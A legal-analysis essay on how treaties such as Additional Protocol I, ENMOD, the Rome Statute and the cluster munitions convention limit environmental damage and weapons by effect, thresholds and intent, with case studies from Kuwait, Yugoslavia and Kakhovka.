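The draft that the Red Cross submitted to the Geneva diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 did not mention the environment. According to *Law-making at the intersection of international environmental, humanitarian and criminal law* (Wyatt, 2010), governments raised the subject themselves. In March 1974 Australia, whose new government had ended the country's part in the Vietnam War, proposed banning both reprisals against the environment and methods of warfare that harm it. A violation would have been a "grave breach", a crime for which any state could prosecute the individuals responsible. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Uganda and North Vietnam made similar proposals.

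The United Kingdom and other states objected, and the conference weakened the text considerably. It kept the ban on reprisals but limited the main prohibition to damage that is "intended, or may be expected", and violating that prohibition was no longer a grave breach. The conference also left environmental articles out of Additional Protocol II, which deals with civil wars, reportedly because rebels were unlikely to apply the laws of war.

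Before delegates settled on the three adjectives, several proposals would have banned methods that upset the balance of nature. Delegates recognised that this could happen on a very small scale, and flattening a clump of trees was one of their examples. They therefore decided that disturbing an ecosystem would not be enough by itself. According to the ICRC, they chose their formula partly because they wanted to coordinate with the parallel talks on ENMOD. Some states, including Hungary, would have preferred a lower threshold.

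Additional Protocol I protects the environment in two articles because delegates disagreed about why it deserved protection. Some wanted to protect nature for its own sake, and others only where damage to it endangered people. The conference adopted both views. Article 35(3), among the basic rules on weapons and tactics, prohibits the damage without mentioning people. Article 55, among the rules on civilian objects, prohibits methods that would cause the same damage and thereby "prejudice the health or survival of the population". The drafters deliberately left out the usual word "civilian" before "population" because the damage might threaten everyone's survival, including that of soldiers and people not yet born.

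The prohibition in Article 55 adds little, since Article 35(3) already bans the same damage whether or not anyone is at risk. Hulme (2010), in *Taking care to protect the environment against damage*, argues that Article 35(3) applies to the seas and to areas that belong to no state, which ENMOD probably does not cover.

Hulme sees more value in Article 55's first sentence, which says that "care shall be taken" to protect the environment. On this reading, armies must take reasonable steps to avoid the damage, which could include assessing an attack's environmental effects beforehand, choosing a different weapon or time, or calling the attack off. The duty also applies to defenders, who could move military targets away from a national park. But the sentence requires care only against widespread, long-term and severe damage. A commander who expects a river to be polluted for two years has no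 duty to act under this sentence, although other rules may require precautions.

### Which states reject the articles as customary law

Customary law can bind states that never joined a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC maintains that the Protocol's ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage has become customary law, although it acknowledges that the United States has persistently objected.

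At least four states reject this view. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol. Canada and France joined but regard the environmental articles as binding only on parties. France (2022) warned the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies and develops international law, against "ill-considered changes to existing international law". France, the United Kingdom and the United States also deny that the ban applies to nuclear weapons.

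American objections to Protocol I's environmental articles developed slowly. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not expect the articles to have "any significant military impact", because the United States had already stopped using Agent Orange. By 1985 they worried that sinking oil tankers or ships carrying hazardous chemicals might pass the threshold, but they still considered the articles acceptable with conditions. In 1987 the Reagan administration decided against ratifying the Protocol as a whole, and a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, called the environmental articles "too broad and ambiguous".

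Biggerstaff and Schmitt consider the American position reasonable. The ICRC has argued that states support the rule in part by refraining from such destruction. Biggerstaff and Schmitt reply that restraint counts only if it is deliberate, and they know of little evidence that any state has given up an operation because of the rule. Very few operations could do damage on this scale, so its absence is weak evidence of what armies think the law requires. Both men have professional ties to the US military, but their argument does not depend on those ties. Wyatt, who writes from outside the military, also doubts that the articles are customary law.

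They also conclude that the dispute hardly matters in practice, because they find it difficult to imagine the United States causing such damage with its current conventional weapons. If they are right, the threshold places almost no limit on the world's most powerful armed forces, whether or not it is customary law.

### Does a threshold license everything below it?

Sands and Galizzi (2012) describe Additional Protocol I as setting "standards and thresholds for permissible harm". Critics of thresholds object that once a treaty states how much destruction is too much, a government can present anything less as lawful. According to Bouvier, the rules aim to keep wartime damage to a tolerable level rather than prevent it altogether. ENMOD's permissiveness was partly deliberate, because American officials chose its threshold so that local rainmaking would remain available.

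Other laws continue to apply below the threshold. The ICRC describes the Protocol's ban as a ceiling on damage that applies in addition to the ordinary rules of war. An attack that poisons a small lake may still be unlawful if the lake is not a military target, or if the damage is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules protect a lake that people depend on better than they protect wilderness, because the United States and Israel do not accept that every part of nature is a civilian object. Israel asks whether civilians use or rely on that part of nature for their health or survival. A remote forest may not meet that test, and a commander would then not have to count damage to it when weighing up an attack. The United States does accept a ban on wanton destruction of the environment, but a commander with a plausible military reason would not break it.

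Without a rule on cumulative damage, an army could also stay below the threshold by destroying a large forest in stages. The ICRC therefore adds up the effects, so that many small patches of damage can together count as widespread.

Defenders of thresholds also argue that powerful states would not have joined without one. The evidence for this is strong in ENMOD's case, since the Joint Chiefs accepted the Pentagon's threshold because they expected to give up little. The evidence from the Protocol is mixed. Its high threshold and other concessions met many of the objections from states such as the United Kingdom, which later ratified. But the United States still did not join, and Matheson complained that the articles were ambiguous as well as broad. The Protocol's threshold was high but undefined, so a cautious government could still worry about where it lay. The United States accepted ENMOD's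 much lower threshold, probably because the treaty covered so few methods and the Understandings defined the threshold's terms.

### Kuwait, 1991

Before they left Kuwait, Iraqi forces burned or damaged nearly 600 oil wells and released between seven and nine million barrels of oil into the sea, according to Biggerstaff and Schmitt. Other counts of the wells are higher, such as Wyatt's figure of about 720. The last fires burned until November 1991. Soot settled on roughly 8,000 square kilometres, about half of Kuwait.

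The damage clearly passed ENMOD's threshold. It covered more than ten times the area that "widespread" requires, the fires lasted for most of a year, and the harm to resources was serious. It is less clear whether burning an oil well counts as an environmental modification technique under ENMOD.

It is less clear that the damage met the Protocol's threshold. The British military manual of 2004, which the ICRC cites, concludes that the damage would probably have been widespread and severe enough if the Protocol had applied. The ICRC reports no such conclusion about whether it was "long-term", and the answer depends on which damage one measures. The smoke cleared soon after firefighters capped the last wells, but oil remained in the desert soil and along the coast for many years.

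Neither treaty bound Iraq, so the question was academic. The US Department of Defense instead accused Iraq of violating older rules against destroying property without military necessity. It argued that burning the wells had no military purpose and was "simply punitive destruction". This argument did not depend on how large an area was damaged or for how long. The compensation Iraq later paid also did not depend on either treaty's threshold. UNEP recalled in a 2009 report, excerpted in the ICRC's *Protecting the Environment during Armed Conflict*, that the war had cast doubt on the adequacy of both treaties. Some experts proposed a fifth Geneva Convention on the environment, but the UN General Assembly only urged states to comply with existing law.

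### Yugoslavia, 1999

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia hit dozens of industrial sites. The best known was at Pančevo on the Danube, where Yugoslavia alleged that NATO had heavily bombed a petrochemical plant, a fertiliser factory and an oil refinery. Wyatt reports that large quantities of toxic chemicals allegedly leaked into the river through a 1.8-kilometre canal. ENMOD did not apply because bombing a factory does not manipulate a natural process.

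A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal reported on the campaign in 2000. It required damage to meet all three of the Protocol's conditions. It took "long-term" to mean years rather than months, and gave the French battlefields of the First World War as an example of damage that would not count. For its facts, it relied on a UNEP task force, which had found serious pollution at several sites, some of it a threat to human health, but no "environmental catastrophe affecting the Balkans region as a whole". The committee concluded that the damage did not reach the threshold, but acknowledged that it lacked alternative and corroborated sources.

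Comparing the damage with the whole region was a poor test of "widespread". The Balkans cover hundreds of thousands of square kilometres, so pollution could cover a thousand times the area in ENMOD's definition without affecting the whole region. The ICRC notes the contrary view that the pollution of the Danube and the air over Yugoslavia was widespread. The committee may still have reached the right result, because the damage also had to be long-term, and investigators in 2000 had little basis for saying how long it would last.

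The 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia produced an easier case. Ethiopia claimed damages for the loss of gum and resin plants, trees, seedlings and terraces, but the claims commission found that the alleged destruction fell well below the Protocol's threshold.

### Kakhovka, 2023

The flood from the Kakhovka dam covered about 600 square kilometres, and most of the water drained away within weeks. The reservoir upstream, a major source of drinking water that had covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, emptied and was still empty in 2025.

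These facts meet ENMOD's thresholds for area, duration and severity. It is still uncertain who destroyed the dam and whether destroying it was an environmental modification technique.

The Protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine, and the area and the human cost probably satisfy "widespread" and "severe", so the case depends on duration. The floodwater receded far too soon to count as long-term damage, but the loss of the reservoir could easily last ten years. It is debatable whether losing an artificial lake counts as damage to the natural environment. The ICRC includes things that people have helped to produce, such as farmland and drinking water, which favours counting the reservoir. But the reservoir dated only from the 1950s, and young willows and poplars soon spread over the exposed bed, so an ecologist could reasonably describe part of the change as the return of the old floodplain.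 The sediment left behind also contains heavy metals, and if they continue to poison the river or the soil, the argument for long-term damage becomes much stronger.

No court appears to have applied either threshold to the disaster. A court that ruled before 2033 would have to rely on a forecast of whether the damage would last ten years.

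## What "regardless of intent" means in these treaties

Damage above the threshold is not enough on its own to violate ENMOD or Additional Protocol I. A court would also have to decide what the state did on purpose and what it could have foreseen. Describing an effect-based ban as a rule that applies "regardless of intent" combines four separate questions, which are settled differently in different treaties.

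An officer who fires artillery at a snowy mountainside and starts an avalanche may have fired deliberately or by accident. If the shot was deliberate, the officer may have wanted to cause the avalanche or only to hit an enemy post. Even an officer who wanted an avalanche may not have foreseen one large enough to destroy a town. The purpose may also be peaceful, since some mountain authorities use artillery to bring down snow safely before it threatens a road.

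The table gives the answers for five rules, two of which concern crimes by individuals. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court. The definition of ecocide comes from a panel of lawyers convened by a campaign group, the Stop Ecocide Foundation, which published it in 2021 as a proposed addition to that statute.

| Rule | Must the act be deliberate? | Must someone intend to change the environment? | Must someone intend or foresee harm on the prohibited scale? | Must the purpose be hostile? |
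|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENMOD | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, military or otherwise hostile |
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 35(3) and 55 | Yes | No | Intended or objectively foreseeable | No, but the rule covers only warfare |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Yes | No | The attacker must know that the harm will occur | No, but the rule covers only attacks in international wars |
| Ecocide, 2021 definition | Yes | No | The accused must know that the harm is substantially likely | No |
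| Test ban's debris clause | In practice, yes | No | No | No |

The answers in the first column are nearly all the same. An accidental explosion at an ammunition store does not count as "employing" a method of warfare. Parties to the test ban promise not to "carry out" prohibited explosions, which implies a decision. They also promise to prevent such explosions, which might cover accidents, but underground nuclear explosions are almost always deliberate.

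### Purpose and scale in ENMOD

ENMOD's conditions exclude accidents and side effects, so "regardless of intent" describes the treaty poorly. The phrase might be right about the scale of the damage, which a state need not have foreseen on Vöneky's reading. That reading fits the text, because Article I covers techniques "having" the prohibited effects, and "deliberate" in Article II describes only the manipulation of natural processes.

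The ICRC's guidelines are more lenient. They apply the ban where there can be "knowledge or inference" that a technique will or probably will cause such damage, and they require parties to inform themselves beforehand as far as possible. But the ICRC took this wording from its study of customary law, where it explains the counterpart of Additional Protocol I. The Understandings support the ICRC's reading better, since they describe their listed phenomena as ones that would cause damage above the threshold or "could reasonably be expected" to. But that sentence explains the list and adds no condition to Article I, so Vöneky's reading seems stronger.

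A related rule sets a stricter test of intent. The ICRC maintains that customary law prohibits using the destruction of nature as a weapon. An army breaks this rule, on the ICRC's reading, only if its specific purpose is to destroy nature, so flooding an area to drown enemy troops would not normally break it. That specific purpose is hard to prove. Commentators have suggested military reasons even for Iraq's conduct in 1991, since the oil in the Gulf could have hindered a landing from the sea and smoke from the wells could have hidden retreating forces.

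### What damage "may be expected"

Additional Protocol I bans a method of warfare if environmental damage above the threshold is "intended, or may be expected". The ban also covers a commander who does not want to ruin a landscape but uses a method that will foreseeably ruin it. An army that burns an oilfield only to hide from enemy aircraft could therefore break the rule.

Under this wording, the army breaks the rule when it uses a method that it should have expected to poison the region, even if a change of wind then spares the region. Damage that nobody could have expected does not break the rule, however severe it is.

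"May be expected" is an objective standard, so a commander can breach the rule despite sincerely believing that no harm would follow. According to the ICRC, the rule covers all damage that is reasonably foreseeable based on information available from all sources. Australia declared that commanders have to decide based on their assessment of the information "which is available to them at the relevant time", and the ICRC lists eleven other states that made declarations on this point. The ICRC also cites the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which applied a similar test to civilian casualties in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. The tribunal considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Under this test, carelessness is no excuse, but a commander is not responsible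 for failing to know a secret that only the enemy held.

Such a standard would reward ignorance if armies could choose not to investigate, so the ICRC requires them to inform themselves about the possible environmental effects of their plans. *The protection of the natural environment under international humanitarian law* (Obregón Gieseken and Murphy, 2023) reports that governments at an expert meeting that year described using geospatial analysis and databases on the environmental effects of military activities. An army with such tools can foresee more damage, so the rule restricts it more. Well-equipped armies also have more means of avoiding the damage, which makes the added restriction less unfair than it may seem.

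Whether damage is foreseeable also depends on whose view of the operation counts. A pilot who drops one bomb on a refinery may reasonably expect little lasting damage, while the staff who planned 200 such strikes can foresee their combined effect. Australia's declaration covers people who plan and decide on attacks as well as those who carry them out. *The Natural Environment in Times of Armed Conflict* (2009) points to evidence that states considered Iraq's plan as a whole, since they condemned the tactic rather than each separate spill or fire.

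The rule depends on what an army could have expected when it used the weapon. Suppose scientists discover in 2030 that a compound in a common explosive stays in groundwater for 40 years. An army that used the explosive in 2026 did not break the rule, because nobody could then have expected the damage. If it used the explosive again in 2031, it would have to take the discovery into account. The ICRC makes the general point that a method whose past consequences were a surprise could meet the threshold if an army used it today.

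The required likelihood of damage is less clear. The ICRC counts damage that is "reasonably foreseeable", but it also writes that a breach presupposes knowing or inferring that a method "will or probably will" cause the damage. Suppose advisers estimate a 30 per cent chance that an attack will poison a river basin for decades. That damage is foreseeable but not probable, so it meets only the first standard. Article 56, on dams, would cover a comparable risk of releasing floodwater, because its wording is "may cause". "May be expected" seems to require more, since people do not usually expect what they think will probably not happen. On that reading, the ban would not cover the 30 per cent risk, however severe the possible damage.

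### The duty to take care

The duty of care in the first sentence of Article 55 helps with such risks. Hulme classifies it as an obligation of conduct rather than result, because the sentence does not require states to "ensure" that the environment is safe. A state can therefore breach the duty without intending or causing damage, for instance by bombing a chemical plant without finding out where the chemicals would go. A state that has taken every reasonable step complies even if a disaster follows.

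The duty is fairly modest. Hulme compares it to taking care when crossing a road, and notes that "care" alone is weaker than the "constant care" that Article 57 of the Protocol requires in military operations. But good faith still requires a proper assessment and active steps to reduce any danger it reveals. Places that are fragile or rich in species need more caution. The planners who face a 30 per cent risk would have to look for a safer way to attack, but they might not have to call the attack off.

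Defenders can take precautions too. Hulme reports that during the Kosovo conflict, the operators of some industrial plants tried to remove hazardous chemicals or make them safe so that bombing would do less damage.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol suggested that this sentence weakens Article 55 to some extent because it leaves room for judgement, but Hulme considers the sentence a key strength. The ban on damage applies separately, so taking care does not excuse prohibited damage, which makes the commentary's concern less serious. If an army carefully assesses an attack, expects it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage, and goes ahead anyway, it has still broken the Protocol.

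### What an individual must know to commit a crime

The Protocol's negotiators rejected Australia's proposal to make environmental destruction a grave breach. *The Natural Environment in Times of Armed Conflict* describes the Rome Statute as the first treaty that expressly made individuals criminally responsible for such destruction. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) applies to a person who intentionally launches an attack "in the knowledge that" it will cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The damage must also be "clearly excessive" in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

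This crime is much narrower than the Protocol's ban. Under the Elements of Crimes, which helps the court's judges interpret the statute, the attacker must actually know, when launching the attack, that it will cause the damage. It is not enough that the attacker suspected this or that a competent adviser would have known it. The prosecutor must also show that the damage was clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage, which is no excuse under the Protocol. *The Natural Environment in Times of Armed Conflict* criticises the provision for being poorly defined and setting a very high damage threshold. It cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which thought it would be extremely difficult to build even a preliminary case on the Protocol's articles. A case under the Rome Statute would also have to prove the attacker's knowledge and the clearly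 excessive damage.

The 2021 panel wanted a crime that would apply more widely, in peace as well as war. It defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed with knowledge of a "substantial likelihood" that they will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage. The panel considered the Rome Statute's usual test too narrow, because it requires awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under the panel's definition, a factory owner who knew of a 30 per cent chance of poisoning a river basin might be guilty, though the panel put no number on "substantial".

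An act is "wanton" if it is committed with reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. An otherwise lawful dam or mine would therefore not be ecocide merely because its builders knew it would do serious damage. If the act is already unlawful, the prosecutor does not have to compare harm with benefit.

The International Criminal Court cannot yet try anyone for ecocide. In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding it to the court's statute. If the members cannot agree by consensus, two thirds of them must vote for the amendment. The amendment would then apply only to members that accept it, starting a year after each one accepts.

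Ecocide is already a crime in Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam and several other countries, according to the ICRC. The criminal codes of the former Soviet countries typically cover mass destruction of plants and animals, poisoning of air or water, and other acts "capable of causing an ecological catastrophe".

### Three cases

In the following hypothetical cases, the states are parties to ENMOD and the Protocol, the damage exceeds the relevant thresholds, and the Rome Statute and the ecocide definition could both apply.

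In the first case, an army shells an enemy base in the mountains, and a slope that geologists considered stable collapses into the valley. The army has not broken ENMOD, because it did not mean to change the landscape. It has not broken the Protocol's ban either, because a well-informed planner would not have expected the landslide. If its staff had checked the available surveys, it probably took enough care. Nobody has committed either crime. If a survey in the army's own files had warned that shelling would bring down the slope, the result under the Protocol would be different. The army still would not have broken ENMOD, because it was not trying to cause a landslide.

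Now suppose an army opens a sluice gate to flood a few fields and stop enemy tanks. The water unexpectedly destroys the riverbank, and the river ruins a whole province. The army deliberately changed the river's flow for a military purpose, so under ENMOD only the scale of the damage is at issue. The state has broken the treaty on Vöneky's reading, but on the ICRC's reading only if it could have inferred that the larger flood was at least probable. The Protocol's ban also depends on whether the larger flood was foreseeable. A commander who honestly expected only some wet fields has not committed either crime.

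On Vöneky's reading, ENMOD can be stricter than the Protocol about unforeseen harm, even though ENMOD requires a hostile purpose. This makes sense because a state that uses uncontrollable natural forces against another country should not escape responsibility just because the damage was greater than it planned.

In the last case, a general orders the bombing of a pesticide factory beside a river and consults nobody. Any competent adviser would have predicted that the chemicals would poison the river basin for decades, which they do. ENMOD does not apply, because the pollution is a side effect of bombing a factory. But the state has broken the Protocol's ban, because the damage was objectively foreseeable, and the duty of care, because it made no assessment.

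The general may still be innocent of both crimes, because the Rome Statute requires actual knowledge that the damage will occur, and the ecocide definition requires actual knowledge that it is substantially likely. Judges might infer that knowledge if, for example, the general had received a written warning.

Another rule makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders "knew, or had reason to know" about them, as the ICRC puts it. This looks closer to the Protocol's objective standard, but it would not help here because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the pilots and planners did not know what the chemicals would do, none of them committed one.

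### Why a state can be responsible without fault

In the pesticide case, the state is responsible for a breach even though there may have been no crime. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not generally require fault, so any mental element has to come from the obligation itself. The words "may be expected" in the Protocol require foreseeability, but the debris clause has no comparable words.

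Under the articles, a state is not responsible for a breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. But a state that merely misjudged a risk is still responsible, and must stop any continuing breach and make full reparation for the injury.

National laws on damage between neighbours use similar reasoning. Wyatt discusses the 1868 English case Rylands v. Fletcher, in which water from a landowner's new reservoir escaped through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The principle was that anyone who collects something dangerous on their land "must keep it in at his peril", so the neighbour did not have to prove carelessness. The argument for this rule is that whoever chooses to run a risk, and benefits from it, should pay for the damage. In 1993 the House of Lords softened the rule by holding that defendants are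 liable only if they could have foreseen that kind of damage.

Making a state's responsibility depend on its intentions also creates a practical problem, because its officials may have different aims and their discussions may remain secret for decades. A minister may want to frighten the enemy, a general to block a road and an engineer to test a new method. A victim state would often find it easier to prove what a competent planner could have expected than what the state intended.

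Criminal law condemns and imprisons particular people, and most legal systems treat it as unjust to do this for harm that a person neither intended nor knew about. The Rome Statute therefore requires both intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. Some national laws punish negligence, or fine polluters without proof of fault, but the penalties are usually much lighter than those for the gravest international crimes. If the only consequence of a breach were a prison sentence, negotiators would have good reason to demand proof of knowledge, but a duty to repair the damage can reasonably apply without that proof.

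### Where the phrase is accurate

"Regardless of intent" accurately describes the test ban's debris clause. As worded, the clause applies whether a state exploded the device to test a weapon or to dig a canal, and even if its engineers expected the debris to stay underground. Governments have not always applied it so strictly. The rule on raising water levels in the 1909 Boundary Waters Treaty also applies whatever a dam's builders intend.

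The phrase "regardless of intent" is only partly right for Additional Protocol I. An army can break the ban without wanting to harm nature, but only if it has reason to expect the harm, so "whether or not the damage was intended" would be accurate. The phrase is wrong for ENMOD, except perhaps about the scale of the damage. It is also misleading for the Rome Statute and the ecocide definition, because an accused person need not want the damage but must know that it will happen or is likely.

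The phrase "regardless of intent" best fits two treaties, both covering narrow activities that a state can plan or avoid. A government worried about leaking debris can bury the device deeper or cancel the explosion. An equally strict rule for all warfare would make an army responsible even for an unexpected landslide it caused, and the only sure way to comply would be not to fight. Additional Protocol I covers much more conduct than the debris clause, and its negotiators limited it by setting a high threshold and requiring foreseeability.

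## Weapons bans that define the weapon by its effects

The test ban's debris clause prohibits a result, so its drafters did not have to describe a device. Negotiators who want to ban a weapon because of the injuries it causes have a harder task, because they must define the weapon. They can define it by the injury, the design or both.

### Fragments that X-rays cannot detect

The *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments* (1980) has only one operative sentence, which prohibits the use of any weapon whose "primary effect" is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. The protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states add separate agreements on particular weapons. Surgeons rely on X-rays to find metal splinters, but may have to search the wound by hand if the splinters are plastic. The patient then suffers more,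 with no further benefit to the attacker.

The sentence names no device or material, but it is easy to apply before anyone is hurt, because a technician can X-ray a fragment in a laboratory. The effect follows directly from the material, so inspectors could check for it almost as easily as they could measure a weight or a length.

"Primary effect" is less precise. Many landmines have plastic cases, and pieces of the case may enter a victim's leg. The protocol does not ban such mines because they injure mainly by blast, although surgeons have the same difficulty finding the fragments. For the weapons it does cover, the protocol bans only use, so a state may still make and store them. Governments gave up little by accepting it, since no army is known to have relied on the weapons it bans.

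### Lasers designed to blind

In 1995 the CCW's members added a protocol on blinding lasers, shortly after manufacturers produced the first such weapons. The protocol defines blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, and it counts eyesight as seriously disabled if it is worse than 20/200 on a standard chart with both eyes open. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what someone with normal sight can read at 200.

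But a laser can blind someone permanently without violating the protocol, which bans only the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to do so, whether or not they also have other functions. It exempts blindness that is a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Suppose two lasers of equal power each blind a soldier. If one was designed to destroy eyes and the other to measure the distance to a tank, only the first is illegal.

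Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they wanted to keep using the lasers. A ban on causing blindness could have made every accidental blinding with a rangefinder a breach. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons instead requires parties to take all feasible precautions against blinding people, much as Article 55 of Additional Protocol I requires care to protect the environment in war.

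McClelland (2003), who reviewed the legality of new weapons for the British army, points out in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that states can interpret a weapon's characteristics so as to exclude it from a treaty's definition. This is a weakness of a test based on design, since a government could, for example, describe a blinding laser as a device for disabling cameras.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) nevertheless counts the laser protocol among the most successful weapons bans. It attributes this partly to the ban coming before any army had fielded the weapons. If that is right, the protocol's success is weak evidence that its wording would have restrained armies that already depended on such weapons.

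### The Red Cross attempt to measure excessive injury

Robin Coupland, a Red Cross surgeon, objected that the ban on blinding laser weapons prohibited a technology instead of its foreseeable effect on people. In *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), he makes the same complaint about the 1899 ban on dum-dum bullets, which have an exposed lead tip and expand in the body. A legal bullet can cause an equally large wound if it travels faster.

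Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I already prohibited weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", but nobody had an objective way to identify them. The SIrUS Project, named after that phrase, tried to develop one. Its experts looked only at injuries that result from a weapon's design. A buried mine tears off a foot by design, whereas a rifle may wound an arm or a head depending on where the user aims.

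The experts combined military data with Red Cross records of 26,636 war-wounded hospital patients to work out what ordinary bullets, bombs and shells do to people. They then proposed four criteria, any one of which would mark a weapon's effects as excessive.

| Proposed criterion | What ordinary weapons do | Examples that Coupland gives |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | They injure no particular part of the body by design | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, buried anti-personnel mines |
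| More than 25% of victims die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | 4.6% of bullet patients and 4.0% of fragment patients died in hospital | Exploding bullets, buried mines, burning weapons |
| Grade 3 wounds, the most serious grade in the Red Cross classification | 9.9% of bullet patients and 8.3% of fragment patients had them | Exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets, buried mines |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Surgeons have well-defined treatments | Blinding lasers, possibly chemical and biological weapons |

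Every weapon that treaties had already banned met at least one of the criteria. This is weaker support than it seems, because the experts knew which weapons were banned when they chose the criteria.

The limits were also very close to the normal figures. Coupland took less than 10 per cent as the normal share of grade 3 wounds, but the margin of error for bullets ran from 9.1 to 10.7 per cent, so the data could not show that ordinary bullets stayed below 10 per cent. Hospital deaths depend on the hospital as well as the weapon, so better surgery could make the same bullet look more acceptable.

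Using ordinary weapons as the baseline also meant that ordinary weapons would nearly always pass, while a weapon that injured people in a new way could fail even if it did less harm. Coupland concedes that it is debatable whether the criteria apply to a chemical that would briefly make soldiers unconscious. Many soldiers would presumably prefer it to being shot. But Coupland argues that nobody knows how to give a safe dose on a battlefield, and that an army might use the chemical to make its bullets more deadly.

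Many doctors supported the project, and the World Medical Association urged its national members to endorse the criteria. Governments were less receptive. In January 2001 the Red Cross held a meeting of experts in Switzerland. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the participating states.

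The main objection was legal. According to McClelland, the criteria supplied "only half the equation" because they left out military necessity. Nobody can call an injury unnecessary without knowing what the army needed to achieve. Coupland had already met this problem with anti-tank weapons, which may kill enough crew members to exceed the mortality limit, and had exempted them because armies need weapons powerful enough to destroy tanks.

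The objection is correct about the law, but it doesn't fully explain why the project failed. By the end of 1999 the Red Cross had revised its proposals to ask states to weigh a weapon's military usefulness against the listed effects, and to consider whether another lawful weapon would do the same job. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) reports that the experts still did not broadly accept the specific proposals. Some governments also disputed the medical data. Nuclear weapons would have met three of the four criteria, which may have made nuclear-armed states wary.

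The experts did agree on the importance of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal. They wanted especially rigorous reviews of weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways. The Red Cross later published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* to help governments conduct these reviews. The numerical limits were thus dropped, and the medical evidence became something for reviewers to consider.

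### Cluster munitions and "unacceptable harm"

The SIrUS criteria would probably not have banned cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Riordan (2014) observes in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that cluster munitions wound soldiers in much the same way as other fragmentation weapons. The objection to them was that they harm civilians, who are often in the area during an attack or find unexploded submunitions afterwards.

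The problem dates back to at least the Second World War, when German aircraft dropped about 1,000 submunitions on the English port of Grimsby. The submunitions killed almost as many people after the raid as during it, according to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2016), published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining.

Thirteen states proposed a ban in the 1970s, but the main users easily defeated it. Later talks under the CCW stalled because they required consensus. States that wanted to keep the weapons suggested exempting those with a dud rate below 1 per cent. This proposal would have defined the ban by an effect, and it had two flaws.

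The 2006 war in Lebanon exposed two problems with regulating cluster munitions by their failure rate. Israel fired up to four million submunitions into the country, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left up to 40,000 unexploded. Actual failure rates were also higher than official ones. *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention* (Hulme 2009) compares the British government's figure of 2.3 per cent for the M85, a submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, with evidence of 5 to 10 per cent in Lebanon. Tests take place on prepared ground, whereas in war submunitions land in trees, on roofs and in soft soil.

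In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Some participants disliked the phrase because it implied that other harm was acceptable. It could also mean either that all cluster munitions cause unacceptable harm or that the treaty should ban only the worst of them. GICHD explains that the negotiating states meant suffering well beyond what other explosive weapons routinely cause. That explains their motive, but an officer could not use it to decide which munitions in a stockpile were banned.

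### Who had to prove what

Early in the process, the negotiators adopted a draft definition that covered every munition designed to release explosive submunitions, and then asked which exceptions to allow, rather than trying to measure unacceptable harm. A government that wanted to keep a particular type had to show why it was acceptable. Borrie (2009) calls this "shifting the burden of proof" in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations.

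The CCW talks had assumed that cluster munitions were lawful, so anyone seeking a complete ban had to show that civilian harm outweighed military advantage across many models and situations. The evidence was poor, partly because the governments using the weapons had not collected it. From 1990 to 2005 the British government made no practical assessment of how its cluster munitions affected civilians in combat. In 2005 a US Defense Department task force found no comprehensive method for recording how reliably American munitions worked in combat.

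When evidence is this thin, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Under the old approach, for example, Britain could have kept the M85 while experts argued over failure rates, but in the conferences that followed Oslo, the same doubt counted against the weapon. Britain tried to keep it until late in the final negotiations in Dublin, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown backed a comprehensive ban. Hulme wonders whether the evidence from Lebanon explains Brown's timing.

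Reversing the burden of proof was easier because several of the governments with the most to lose were absent. The United States stayed away, partly because the other states refused a general exemption for "smart" cluster munitions. A reversed burden of proof binds only states that join the treaty, so it cannot by itself make a reluctant military power give up a weapon.

### The five features that replaced the effect

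States meeting in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. It forbids using, making or keeping munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition does not depend on a munition's age, sophistication or reliability.

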